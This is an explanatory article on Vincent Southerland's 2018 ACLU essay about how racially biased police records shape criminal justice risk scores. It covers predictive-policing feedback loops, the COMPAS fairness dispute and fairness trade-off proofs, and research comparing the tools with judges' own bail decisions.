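# Vincent Southerland's 2018 ACLU Essay on AI and Criminal Justice Data

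## What does the essay argue?

"With AI and Criminal Justice, the Devil Is in the Data" is an essay by Vincent Southerland, an American civil rights lawyer and former public defender. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy organisation, published it on its website on 9 April 2018. It discusses the software and scoring sheets that police and courts use to forecast crime, rearrest and missed court dates. Southerland argues that the data used for these forecasts comes from racially biased policing, and that tools built on it will repeat the bias unless their users set out to prevent it.

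When he wrote the essay, Southerland was executive director of the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law at New York University School of Law, a post he had held since February 2017. NYU Law's *Faculty Director* page lists his earlier jobs. He clerked for two federal judges and worked as a staff attorney at the Bronx Defenders, a public defender office in New York. He then spent seven years at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights law organisation, where he represented people sentenced to death in the South and led the fund's advocacy on race and policing. From 2015 he was a federal public defender in New York.

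Southerland had encountered risk scores in court long before he wrote about them. In a 2022 article by NYU Law, he recalled citing a score to the judge when it favoured a client in the Bronx, and suggesting problems with the calculation when it did not. He did not think much then about the wider role of the tools. By 2018 he was asking about the records on which all of the scores were based.

The essay ran in an ACLU series on artificial intelligence and civil liberties. In the series introduction, *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Less Free?*, the ACLU complained that companies keep their source code secret, so people cannot contest decisions made with it. It also accepted that automated tools are appropriate for government in many contexts, given safeguards. Other contributors included Ito (2018), of the MIT Media Lab, and Reisman, Whittaker and Crawford, of the AI Now Institute, whose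 accountability proposal Southerland discusses near the end of his essay. According to a note under Southerland's essay, the views in it are not necessarily the ACLU's.

### How a risk score is made

Southerland calls all the tools "risk assessment tools" and notes that people also call them artificial intelligence, automated decision-making or predictive analytics. The label "artificial intelligence" may suggest something more sophisticated than what most courts use. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) reported that AI in this field still consisted mostly of conventional statistics, such as regression. The simplest tools just add up a list of factors.

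Whether a tool that only adds up points counts as AI depends on the definition. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, research laboratories and civil society groups, describes risk assessment tools as "basic forms of AI", but acknowledges that some textbook definitions would exclude them. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) notes that the debate continues and uses a definition broad enough to include rules-based tools. Most of Southerland's argument does not depend on the answer, because a paper checklist can carry bias, just as a neural network can, if someone worked out the points from biased records.

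The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, sets out the usual method. Developers start with a large table of past cases. Each row is a person. Some columns hold factors such as age and number of prior arrests, and another holds the outcome that the developers want to predict, often whether police arrested the person again within two years. The developers then look for the weights that best connect the factors to the outcome. In a simple tool, the score for a new person is a weighted sum:

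score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

The last stage is to divide the range of scores into bands, such as low, medium and high, or ranks from 1 to 10. A rank places a person relative to other people, so even the top rank can mean that the predicted event is unlikely. The Department of Justice cites a comparison of several pretrial tools in one state, in which between a sixth and a quarter of people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence.

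The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a pretrial tool of this kind. Its nine factors, listed in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's guide *How the PSA Works*, include age at arrest, any pending charge, prior convictions, missed court dates and earlier sentences to incarceration. The tool uses different combinations of these factors to assign points for three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Points for the first two are converted to scales from 1 to 6, and points for the third determine whether a violence flag is present. In the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the tool's creators stated that the points reflect how strongly each factor is related to the outcome, and that the tool does not use race, ethnicity or geography.

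The PSA predicts arrest. APPR's definition of a new criminal arrest covers custodial arrests and arrests by citation or summons, all of which are police actions. Developers have no complete record of crimes to use instead. As The Appeal points out, many crimes lead to no arrest, and police routinely arrest people who have committed no crime.

Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of the people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but that police arrest half of the offenders in the more heavily policed neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The recorded rearrest rates are then 15 per cent and 7.5 per cent, even though people in both offended at the same rate. A model that predicts rearrest accurately will rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood as the greater risk. It can do so without data on where they live, because heavier policing also leaves them with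 more prior arrests, which these models commonly use as a factor.

### From patrol to parole

Southerland discusses the tools in the order a person might encounter them, beginning with patrol. Police departments analyse past records to predict where crime will occur, and send officers there. According to the Department of Justice, the inputs include calls for service, crime incidents and arrests. Southerland does not distinguish between these kinds of data, although officers decide whether to make an arrest, while residents decide whether to call the police.

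Southerland's example of forecasts about people is Chicago, where he writes that predictive tools analyse "complex social networks through publicly accessible data" to find likely perpetrators and victims of violence. He is right about the purpose: the Chicago police kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored people on how likely they were to be the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. But his account of the data does not match the version in use when he wrote. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists that version's inputs: age at latest arrest; arrests for weapons, narcotics and violence; incidents as the victim of a shooting or serious assault; the trend in a person's involvement in crime; and gang affiliation. An earlier version had counted arrests alongside another person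 at risk, which may be the network analysis he had in mind.

The correction strengthens Southerland's argument, because the list relied on police records more heavily than he knew. Chicago police scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, a total of 399,412 people as of July 2018. Someone who had been shot but had no arrest received no score. Arrests counted even if the charges were later dropped or the person was acquitted. The department used the scores to help refer people to social services, but district commanders could also use them to choose repeat offenders for enhanced prosecution. The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

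After an arrest, a judge must decide whether to jail the accused until trial or release them. Pretrial tools such as the PSA are meant to inform that decision by estimating whether the person will miss court or be rearrested. The PSA leaves the decision to the judge. Each jurisdiction that adopts it must write its own table matching scores to release conditions, so the same score can have different consequences in different places.

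Southerland then says that some states have used "these pre-trial tools" at sentencing and parole. This is a little imprecise, because the Department of Justice lists separate instruments for sentencing, and separate scales for pretrial release and reoffending within COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool. Tools do get used beyond their original purpose, though. The Appeal notes that COMPAS began as case management software for corrections departments, and that courts now commonly use it in sentencing. A mistaken high score can lead to needless detention and a lost job before trial, and to a substantially longer time in prison at sentencing or parole.

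### The argument in steps

Southerland does not number his steps, but the reasoning separates into five factual claims and one value judgement:

1. **Police in some American cities have enforced the law in a racially biased way.** This is a factual claim. Southerland supports it with figures on stops, citations and arrests from Ferguson, Newark and New York City.
2. **The records carry that bias.** This is also factual. Stops, citations and arrests are enforcement data, meaning records that police create by acting. If officers single out Black residents, the records will over-represent them.
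3. **Models treat the records as a measure of behaviour.** This is a factual claim about how the tools work. Southerland expects most algorithms to take the disparities for a real pattern of criminal conduct.
4. **The predictions direct more policing to the same places.** This is factual, and it depends on what a department does with a forecast.
5. **The new records appear to confirm the predictions.** This is factual too. More officers meet more people and make more arrests, which then count as evidence of crime. Southerland takes his name for the cycle, "a pernicious feedback loop", from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil.
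6. **People should not add tools to the justice system that make racism and inequality worse.** This is a value judgement, and the recommendations need it.

The figures alone do not justify the word "biased" in the opening claim. They show a disparity between a group's share of the population and its share of arrests. Calling that disparity bias also requires believing that differences in offending do not account for it. Southerland takes this view, writing that police in the three cities acted on a false assumption that racially biased policing was an effective way to fight crime, and that in Ferguson they were also raising revenue for the city.

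The feedback loop fits patrol much better than the courtroom, because a bail score does not send officers anywhere, and the essay passes quickly over this difference. For bail and sentencing, the argument has to be that biased policing gives a person a longer record, which raises the score, and that the higher score makes detention more likely. The Department of Justice cites scholars who suggest a different loop, in which contact with the justice system raises a person's assessed risk, which then leads to more contact. Southerland does not describe that mechanism. On court tools, he cites a finding by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk.

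Southerland also overlooks differences between tools. The Chicago list counted arrests even when they didn't lead to convictions. Most of the PSA's criminal history factors are convictions, so a court has at least reviewed the charge, although the PSA still predicts arrests. Enforcement data can therefore distort one tool's inputs more than another's, but Southerland's "garbage in, garbage out" gives readers no way to tell how much.

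Southerland does not compare the tools with judges who decide without them, so a reader could accept all five factual claims and still want the tools, believing that judges do worse without them. The Partnership on AI lists four standards by which people judge risk tools: perfect fairness, the best fairness that the available data allow, improvement on present human decisions, and improvement on other possible reforms. Southerland names none of them. He comes closest when he complains in his opening that officials turned to technology "rather than scrapping everything and starting anew", which suggests that he would compare the tools with deeper reform.

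### Conditions for use, and their limits

Southerland accepts the use of the tools only if the people using them confront racism directly and make its eradication the ultimate goal of any tool. A pretrial tool that was equally accurate for Black and white defendants but left the racial gap in the jail population unchanged would presumably fail this standard.

Southerland argues that the tools must account for any bias the data reveal, but he does not say how. A developer might discard arrests for minor offences, count only convictions, or set different cut-offs for different groups. Who gets a high score would depend on which of these the developer chose, and using different cut-offs would raise legal questions that the essay does not discuss.

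Southerland also wants officials to give special weight to affected communities and people who have been through the justice system, so that their experience informs how the numbers are interpreted. He calls for public accountability as well, giving the example of algorithmic impact assessments, which publicly describe and review automated systems that an agency uses or plans to use.

Southerland's broadest condition is that officials should use the tools only within a system devoted to "due process, fairness, and decarceration", the last of these meaning a reduction in the number of people behind bars. Decarceration is a political aim, and a reader could share his worries about data without sharing it. Southerland also opens by describing a system in crisis that neither rehabilitates people nor keeps the public safe, so a strict reading of this condition would rule out a great many American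 courts and bring his conditions close to a moratorium on the tools.

Southerland's closing sentence is about how reformers can ensure that the tools serve the public good, and he never calls for a ban. He calls the reformers "well-intended" and describes the tools as an attempt to correct bias. He accuses police departments and the wider justice system of racial discrimination, but does not accuse the tools' designers of meaning harm.

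The essay also lacks a test that a tool must pass before anyone adopts it. Southerland sets no minimum accuracy or limit on the difference in error rates between racial groups, and he does not say who should decide whether his conditions are met. The impact assessment he describes is a procedure in which agencies list their algorithms, independent auditors get access to them, agencies build their own expertise, and the public can dispute how the tools are used. An agency could do all of this and still adopt a tool whose error rates differ greatly between racial groups.

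## Do biased police records make crime predictions biased?

Southerland's figures for the three cities come from official findings, and he copied them accurately. He reports that Black people made up 67 per cent of Ferguson's population but 85 per cent of vehicle stops, 90 per cent of citations and 93 per cent of arrests. The same numbers, covering 2012 to 2014, appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015). His figures for the Black share of charges, 95 per cent for jaywalking and 94 per cent for disobeying an officer, are also in that report, but the second is slightly selective. Ferguson police charged one section of the municipal code under two names, "Failure to Comply" and "Failure to Obey", and his figure covers only one of them. The Black share under the other was 89 per cent.

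His Newark figures match the Justice Department's 2014 report on that city's police. His New York figures come from Scheindlin (2013), the federal ruling in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al* on the city's stop-and-frisk programme. Police there made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Of the people stopped, 52 per cent were Black and 31 per cent Hispanic, which adds up to Southerland's 83 per cent. Police made no arrest and issued no summons in 88 per cent of all stops. Readers need to compare the 83 per cent with the two groups' combined share of the city's residents, which was about 52 per cent in 2010, but Southerland leaves that figure out.

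### From disparity to bias

A group's share of stops can differ from its share of residents for several reasons. Police may patrol more where more people call for help, the people they stop may live elsewhere, or one group may offend more often. Ferguson officials argued that many drivers on their roads came from neighbouring towns with larger Black populations. The investigators checked this against the zip codes on 53,850 summonses and estimated that the drivers' home areas were 63 per cent Black, slightly less than Ferguson itself.

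In the New York case, the city's experts compared the racial make-up of the people stopped with that of local crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because the great majority of people stopped were innocent, and there was no reason to assume that innocent people in an area resemble its suspects. She preferred the method of the plaintiffs' expert, who accounted for both local population and local crime rates. The expert found that police made more stops in areas with more Black and Hispanic residents, even when the crime rate was the same.

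Comparing what happened to people after a stop avoids the benchmark problem. Ferguson officers searched 11 per cent of the Black drivers they stopped and 5 per cent of the white drivers. They found contraband in 24 per cent of searches of Black people and 30 per cent of searches of white people. (The investigators say searches of Black people were 26 per cent less likely to find contraband, which seems to compare odds; the percentage is a fifth lower.) In New York, officers seized weapons from 1.0 per cent of the Black people they stopped and 1.4 per cent of the white people.

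Hit rates like these suggest, but don't prove, that officers searched Black people on weaker grounds. Officers could use the same standard for everyone, searching any driver who seemed to have at least a one-in-ten chance of carrying contraband, and the white hit rate would still be higher if the white drivers above that threshold tended to be far above it.

Two other findings bear more directly on whether police records misrepresent behaviour. Black drivers received 72 per cent of the speeding citations that Ferguson officers issued using radar or laser, and 80 per cent of those based on another method, such as judging by eye, or on no specified method. When New York police took action after a stop, they were 30 per cent more likely to choose arrest over a summons for Black people than for white people suspected of the same crime. If a Black suspect is arrested and a white suspect gets a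 summons, a risk assessment tool that counts arrests would score them differently for the same suspected conduct.

The investigations also found large numbers of unlawful stops. Scheindlin estimated that New York had at least 200,000, under 5 per cent of all stops there, but thought the true number was far higher. This was because officers had not filled in a form for every stop, and the expert had cautiously not counted a stop as unjustified if the officer ticked only "Furtive Movements" and "High Crime Area". In Newark, the Justice Department found that about three-quarters of pedestrian stop reports gave no adequate legal reason.

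All this is good evidence for Southerland's claim that police in these cities enforced the law in a biased way, and that the bias got into their records. The Ferguson investigators said that differences in offending could not explain the burden on Black residents. It is much less clear how far the bias distorted the arrest data, because neither they nor Scheindlin estimated how many offences by each group went unrecorded. The most striking New York figure, the 88 per cent of stops in which police took no further action, doesn't help answer this, because those stops are not in the data of a model trained on arrests.

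Court oversight of the three departments has since diverged. The New Jersey Institute for Social Justice, which served on Newark's monitoring team, reports in *Newark Police's Consent Decree* that a judge ended the city's consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, on 19 November 2025. The federal government supported the city's request to end the decree, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Terminates Newark Police Department's Consent Decree*. Ferguson's decree is still in force. At a July 2026 hearing, the judge told the city, which was struggling with budget cuts, that "we're getting so close", according to the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *United States of America v. City of Ferguson, Missouri* (2026).

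New York is further behind. The court's monitor, Denerstein (2026), wrote in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* that the police had yet to reach substantial compliance after twelve years of oversight. Their records are also still incomplete. According to *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026), the department's reporting left out almost 10,000 stops in 2025.

### When predictions direct patrols

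Suppose two areas each have 1,000 residents and 100 offenders. Police have patrolled the first area more heavily and caught 30 offenders there and 10 in the second, so arrest data make the first look three times as dangerous. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to arrests, the first area gets three-quarters of them. Assuming patrols are equally good at finding offenders in both areas, they will again make about 30 arrests in the first and 10 in the second, and the ratio stays at 3 to 1. If the department instead sends nine-tenths of its patrols to the area with more arrests, the next count will be about 36 to 4, and the ratio grows to 9 to 1.

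Whether the bias stays the same or gets worse depends on how a department uses the forecast. Southerland describes only the case where it gets worse. He quotes Cathy O'Neil's line that "the policing itself spawns new data, which justifies more policing", but her account in *Weapons of Math Destruction* is narrower than his. She worried mainly about departments that feed nuisance offences, such as vagrancy and small drug sales, into the model, because these go unrecorded unless an officer sees them.

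*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the feedback loop mathematically. It represents police records as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour. The paper assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which is generous to the police.

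If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols going to the first area settles at a random value, with odds set by the starting records. The value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With 30 balls for the first area and 10 for the second, the average is 75 per cent and most draws fall between about 60 and 87 per cent, although the correct share is 50 per cent. More data do not correct the error, because the department collects data in proportion to its mistaken estimate.

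If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, with probability 1. This happens even when the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, where a fair allocation would be close to an even split.

The model's loop differs slightly from the one Southerland describes, because the runaway ends in the area that really has more crime, even if the other area started with more recorded crime. But this can take so long that, for practical purposes, the biased starting records determine the outcome. An example is the same starting records of 30 and 10, with true rates of 10 per cent in the first area and 11 per cent in the second. If both counts grow at their average pace, the first has to grow about 59,000-fold (3 to the power of 10) before the second catches up, by which time police will have recorded about 1.8 million crimes in each area.

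### The Oakland simulation

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated the loop with real police data in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They asked what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol, a commercial program for predictive policing, to look for drug crime. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely for a while. Its forecast for an area is

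predicted rate = background rate + sum over past crimes of θω·e^(−ω × time since the crime)

where θ sets how strongly one crime raises the forecast and ω sets how fast the effect fades. The only inputs are recorded incidents, so PredPol forecasts where police will record crime.

Lum and Isaac gave the program Oakland's past drug records. To estimate actual drug use, they built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health data. When they added crimes discovered by the simulated patrols, the forecasts moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same places. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes these as predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

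The Oakland data also suggest how large the distortion in police records can be. Ensign and colleagues, who reused the data, report that police had recorded 609 incidents in the top district and 7 in another that the researchers picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. The estimated numbers of daily drug use incidents in the two districts were 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Some of the difference between these ratios may be legitimate, since an estimate of drug use does not measure street dealing, and residents may want police to deal with an open drug market, but it is hard to believe that these reasons explain most of it.

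With discovered crimes as the only new data, the urn model ended up sending every patrol to the top district, when the estimated rates called for 61 per cent. Most departments also have reports from residents, though, and these can arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Suppose that reports follow the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries. If a and b are the true rates in the two areas, and x is the share of patrols that goes to the first, then x settles where

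x = (ax + a) / (ax + a + b(1 − x) + b)

In the numerator, ax is what officers find in the first area and a is what its residents report. The Oakland rates give about 66 per cent, compared with the correct 61. This error is much milder than sending every patrol to one district, which suggests that the danger depends heavily on how much of the data police generate themselves. But in the paper's simulations of PredPol itself, the software still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

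Ensign and colleagues also propose a fix that doesn't require changing the software. For each area, a department would discard records of some of the crimes its officers discover there, at a rate equal to the area's share of patrols. In the two-area example, it would discard three-quarters of the 30 arrests and one-quarter of the 10, leaving 7.5 in each area. In the simulations, the corrected forecasts settled around the true rates.

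The adjustment corrects for where police go, but not for what they do there. If officers in one area arrest people for conduct they would ignore in the other, or stop Black people on weaker suspicion, the counts will still be wrong after the adjustment. The paper says its solution might fail if recorded crime does not track true crime, and Southerland argues that it does not in Ferguson, Newark and New York.

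### Trials in Los Angeles and Chicago

The best evidence on the other side comes from a Los Angeles field trial reported by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Each day, officers received a patrol map from either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm had picked, but no more than expected given the higher crime there. Brantingham and Mohler had an interest in the result because they had co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol, but random assignment is a strong design.

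The trial's result is compatible with Lum and Isaac's. The trial tested whether the algorithm was worse than the analyst. If both worked from the same records, both could have sent officers to the same over-policed streets, and the arrests would have looked alike however biased the records were. The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because crimes recorded on algorithm days and analyst days went into one shared history. Its forecasts were for burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which police mostly learn about from victims, while Lum and Isaac had chosen drug crime, where the loop should be strongest.

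Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and the chief cited its cost. Chicago had already ended its Strategic Subject List. *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), by Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated the list's 2013 pilot, which named 426 people. People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. One possible reason is that detectives used the list to look for suspects. If so, being on the list led to arrests, which later versions of the score used as an input. That would be a feedback loop affecting individual people, but the evaluation did not test for one, and the pilot was very different from the version that scored almost 400,000 people.

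### How far the argument reaches

Police discretion affects some records much more than others. A burglary usually enters the records because the victim calls. Police can still decline to record it, and people who distrust the police may not call, so burglary reports are also an imperfect measure of crime. But sending more officers to a street doesn't increase burglary reports the way it increases jaywalking arrests.

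Within Ferguson's police department, the racial makeup of those charged varied by offence. Black people made up 95 per cent of those charged with jaywalking, which officers can easily ignore. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they made up a relatively low proportion of those charged with drunk driving or with speeding on state roads and highways. Some of this difference may reflect who uses the highways, but it is what one would expect if police discretion caused much of the disparity.

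Recent evidence from New York supports the same conclusion. Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*, describes a review of 603 stops by units whose officers mostly start encounters themselves rather than respond to emergency calls. In 2025 these units made unconstitutional stops at a higher rate than the rest of the department, and 91 per cent of the people they stopped were Black or Hispanic. The city created some of the units to look for guns in high-crime neighbourhoods, so their location explains part of the 91 per cent, but it does not excuse the unlawful stops. A forecast built on these units' arrests would deserve much less trust than one built on emergency calls.

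Convictions are more reliable than arrests, but how much more depends on the court. Ferguson's municipal court was 68 per cent less likely to dismiss cases against Black defendants than cases against other defendants, and the investigators concluded that it did not act as a check on unlawful police conduct.

Missed court dates depend least on the police, because courts record them, but they can still be misleading. The investigators met a Black woman who had parked illegally once, in 2007, and received two citations and a $151 fine. She went through periods of homelessness and missed court dates and payments, for which the city charged her seven times with failure to appear. Police arrested her twice, and she spent six days in jail. A tool that counted those arrests and charges without considering their cause would rate her a serious risk, even though they all stemmed from one parking violation.

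## Would better data make risk scores fair, and are judges fairer without them?

Southerland's only evidence about the scores of actual defendants is ProPublica's 2016 study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. He accurately reports its finding about wrong high-risk labels, but he describes the study as covering risk assessments at both bail hearings and sentencing. The reporters in fact measured errors only in pretrial scores and discarded scores from parole, probation and other stages.

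*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens with two people arrested over thefts of about $80. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had a record of juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8 out of 10 on COMPAS. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Reporters could find a pair like this for any imperfect tool, so the case against COMPAS depends on the statistics.

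According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the newsroom obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office, kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. It then checked whether police had arrested each person for a new offence within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It compared errors using the 7,214 people for whom it had two full years of records. COMPAS ranks people from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest.

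| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share labelled higher risk, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share labelled low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share with a new arrest, among people labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

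Southerland's summary covers only the false positive rates. He leaves out the 2016 reply from Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS. Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that Northpointe argued a high-risk label should be equally reliable for every race, and showed that COMPAS met this standard. ProPublica's own figures support the company on this point. Black defendants with a higher-risk label were slightly more likely to be arrested again than white defendants with the same label.

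Some critics also thought ProPublica set its cut-off too low by counting medium scores. But when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10, the racial gap in false positives grew from about double to triple.

### Why the two standards conflict

ProPublica's and Northpointe's numbers were both correct. Chouldechova proved that when two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool cannot give them equal predictive values and also equal error rates.

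Take two groups of 1,000 people. Police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. In both groups the tool flags 60 per cent of the people whom police later rearrest, and 60 per cent of its flags are correct.

In group A, the tool correctly flags 300 people. If those are 60 per cent of its flags, it must flag 500 people in all, 200 of them wrongly. Since 500 people in group A are not rearrested, the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 per cent. In group B, the tool correctly flags 180 people and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who are not rearrested, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent. Someone who is not rearrested is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, although 60 per cent of flags are correct in both groups.

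Chouldechova's general formula is

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × (1 − false negative rate)

A developer could lower group A's false positive rate to 17 per cent and keep 60 per cent of its flags correct, but the tool would then flag only 26 per cent of the people in group A whom police later rearrest. Chouldechova found a similar trade-off in the Broward data, where lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white rate in this way would mean missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants with a new arrest, instead of 28 per cent. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let predictive values differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. The same label would then indicate a different likelihood of rearrest for each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to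 treat defendants with the same label differently.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, about 30 per cent of people with a score of 30 per cent are rearrested. The average score of people who are rearrested should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who are not.

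The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people without a rearrest, and y the average score of people with one. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it also applies to a judge's private estimates.

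The gap in false positive rates that Southerland cites therefore does not by itself show that COMPAS was badly made or its data corrupt. The gap still does harm. If every flag in the example led to 30 days in jail, people in group A who stayed out of trouble would lose 12 days on average, and those in group B about 5.

### Rearrest and reoffending

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by rearrest, so their dispute left out the problem with data that Southerland raises. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one group, a tool can pass either side's test and still score people inaccurately.

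Suppose police catch five-sixths of reoffenders in group A and three-quarters in group B, whether or not the tool flagged them, and never arrest an innocent person. If 300 of group A's 500 flagged people are rearrested, then 360 of them reoffended, or 72 per cent. If 180 of group B's 300 flagged people are rearrested, then 240 reoffended, or 80 per cent. The tool still passes Northpointe's test, but a flag is now weaker evidence against someone in group A than against someone in group B.

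Chouldechova acknowledges this problem. She notes that American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015, so some people recorded as law-abiding may well have reoffended. She writes that tests of fairness may mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. The data could overstate or understate a group's risk. Evidence from Ferguson and Oakland suggests that police over-record minor and drug offences by Black people. But if police solve fewer burglaries in Black neighbourhoods, a tool that predicts burglary arrests would underrate the risk there.

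Better data would correct these misjudgements. The fairness standards conflict only when base rates differ, so better data would also ease that conflict to the extent that unequal enforcement causes the difference. Southerland wants tools to account for bias in the records, but developers rarely know true offending rates, so they usually have to guess how much to correct.

### Prediction from accurate data

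In *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 *Yale Law Journal* article, Mayson argues that even accurate data would not solve the problem. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, so if an event happened more often to Black people, any sound method will predict it more often for them. This is true whether police caused the difference by arresting unequally or poverty or segregation led to a real difference in offending.

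She uses this to criticise three common proposals. Removing inputs that correlate with race makes the tool less accurate and can't remove the disparity while the predicted event itself occurs at different rates across races. Equalising the results across races hides what the data show without bringing the results closer to any known truth. Rejecting algorithms, which she compares to discarding "the precise mirror for the cloudy one", returns the prediction to judges, who also rely on the past.

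Mayson agrees with much of what Southerland says about arrests. She calls rearrest a poor proxy for crime, and says that if no data fairly represent serious crime, courts have no basis for predicting it and shouldn't predict "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to measure. But Southerland locates the problem in the data, while Mayson would expect racial disparity to remain even if the records were thoroughly corrected. Better data would make the scores more accurate, but courts using them could still jail more Black defendants.

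Mayson's main remedy is for courts to respond to high risk scores with support where possible. Someone likely to miss a hearing, for example, would get a reminder or a lift to court instead of being jailed. Prediction errors would then do much less damage. Her proposal is close to Southerland's demand that courts use the tools only in a system committed to decarceration, though her reasoning is different.

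### Judges without scores

The usual defence of the tools is that judges predict badly and have biases of their own. The most influential evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers. According to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), Kleinberg and his colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict misconduct before trial, then simulated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to release.

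Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers got around much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges at random. Lenient judges released some of the people a strict judge would have jailed, so the researchers could see how such people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what those defendants would have done.

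In the simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent with no more crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. They gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and treating low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous.

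"Crime" in this study mainly means failing to appear in court. Missed court dates depend less on policing than arrests do, so the results are harder for Southerland to dismiss.

The study does not show that the tools courts use are better than judges. Its model was more sophisticated than the points systems in most courtrooms, and the gains depend on the model's choices replacing the judge's. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also discuss a 2024 analysis of the same data by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing them all helped depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct.

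*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that a tool already in use, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, did worse than judges. If judges had followed its recommendations automatically, they would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who would have stayed out of trouble than they did with their own decisions.

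### Repair, conditions or rejection

In 2018, people who accepted that risk scores could be biased still disagreed about what to do. Chouldechova favoured repairing the tools. She warned against abandoning them because of "negative headlines", citing a large literature in which data-driven tools predicted more accurately than professionals. She also wanted proof that each tool was free of biases that would cause unequal harm where courts used it.

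In July 2018, three months after Southerland's essay, more than 100 civil rights and community groups issued a joint statement urging courts not to use pretrial risk assessment tools. They also set out safeguards for places that used the tools anyway. Southerland's position was between the groups' and Chouldechova's, since he would allow the tools under conditions. In practice he was closer to the groups, because his conditions concern the whole justice system, and no developer can meet them by improving a tool.

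### What judges do with the scores

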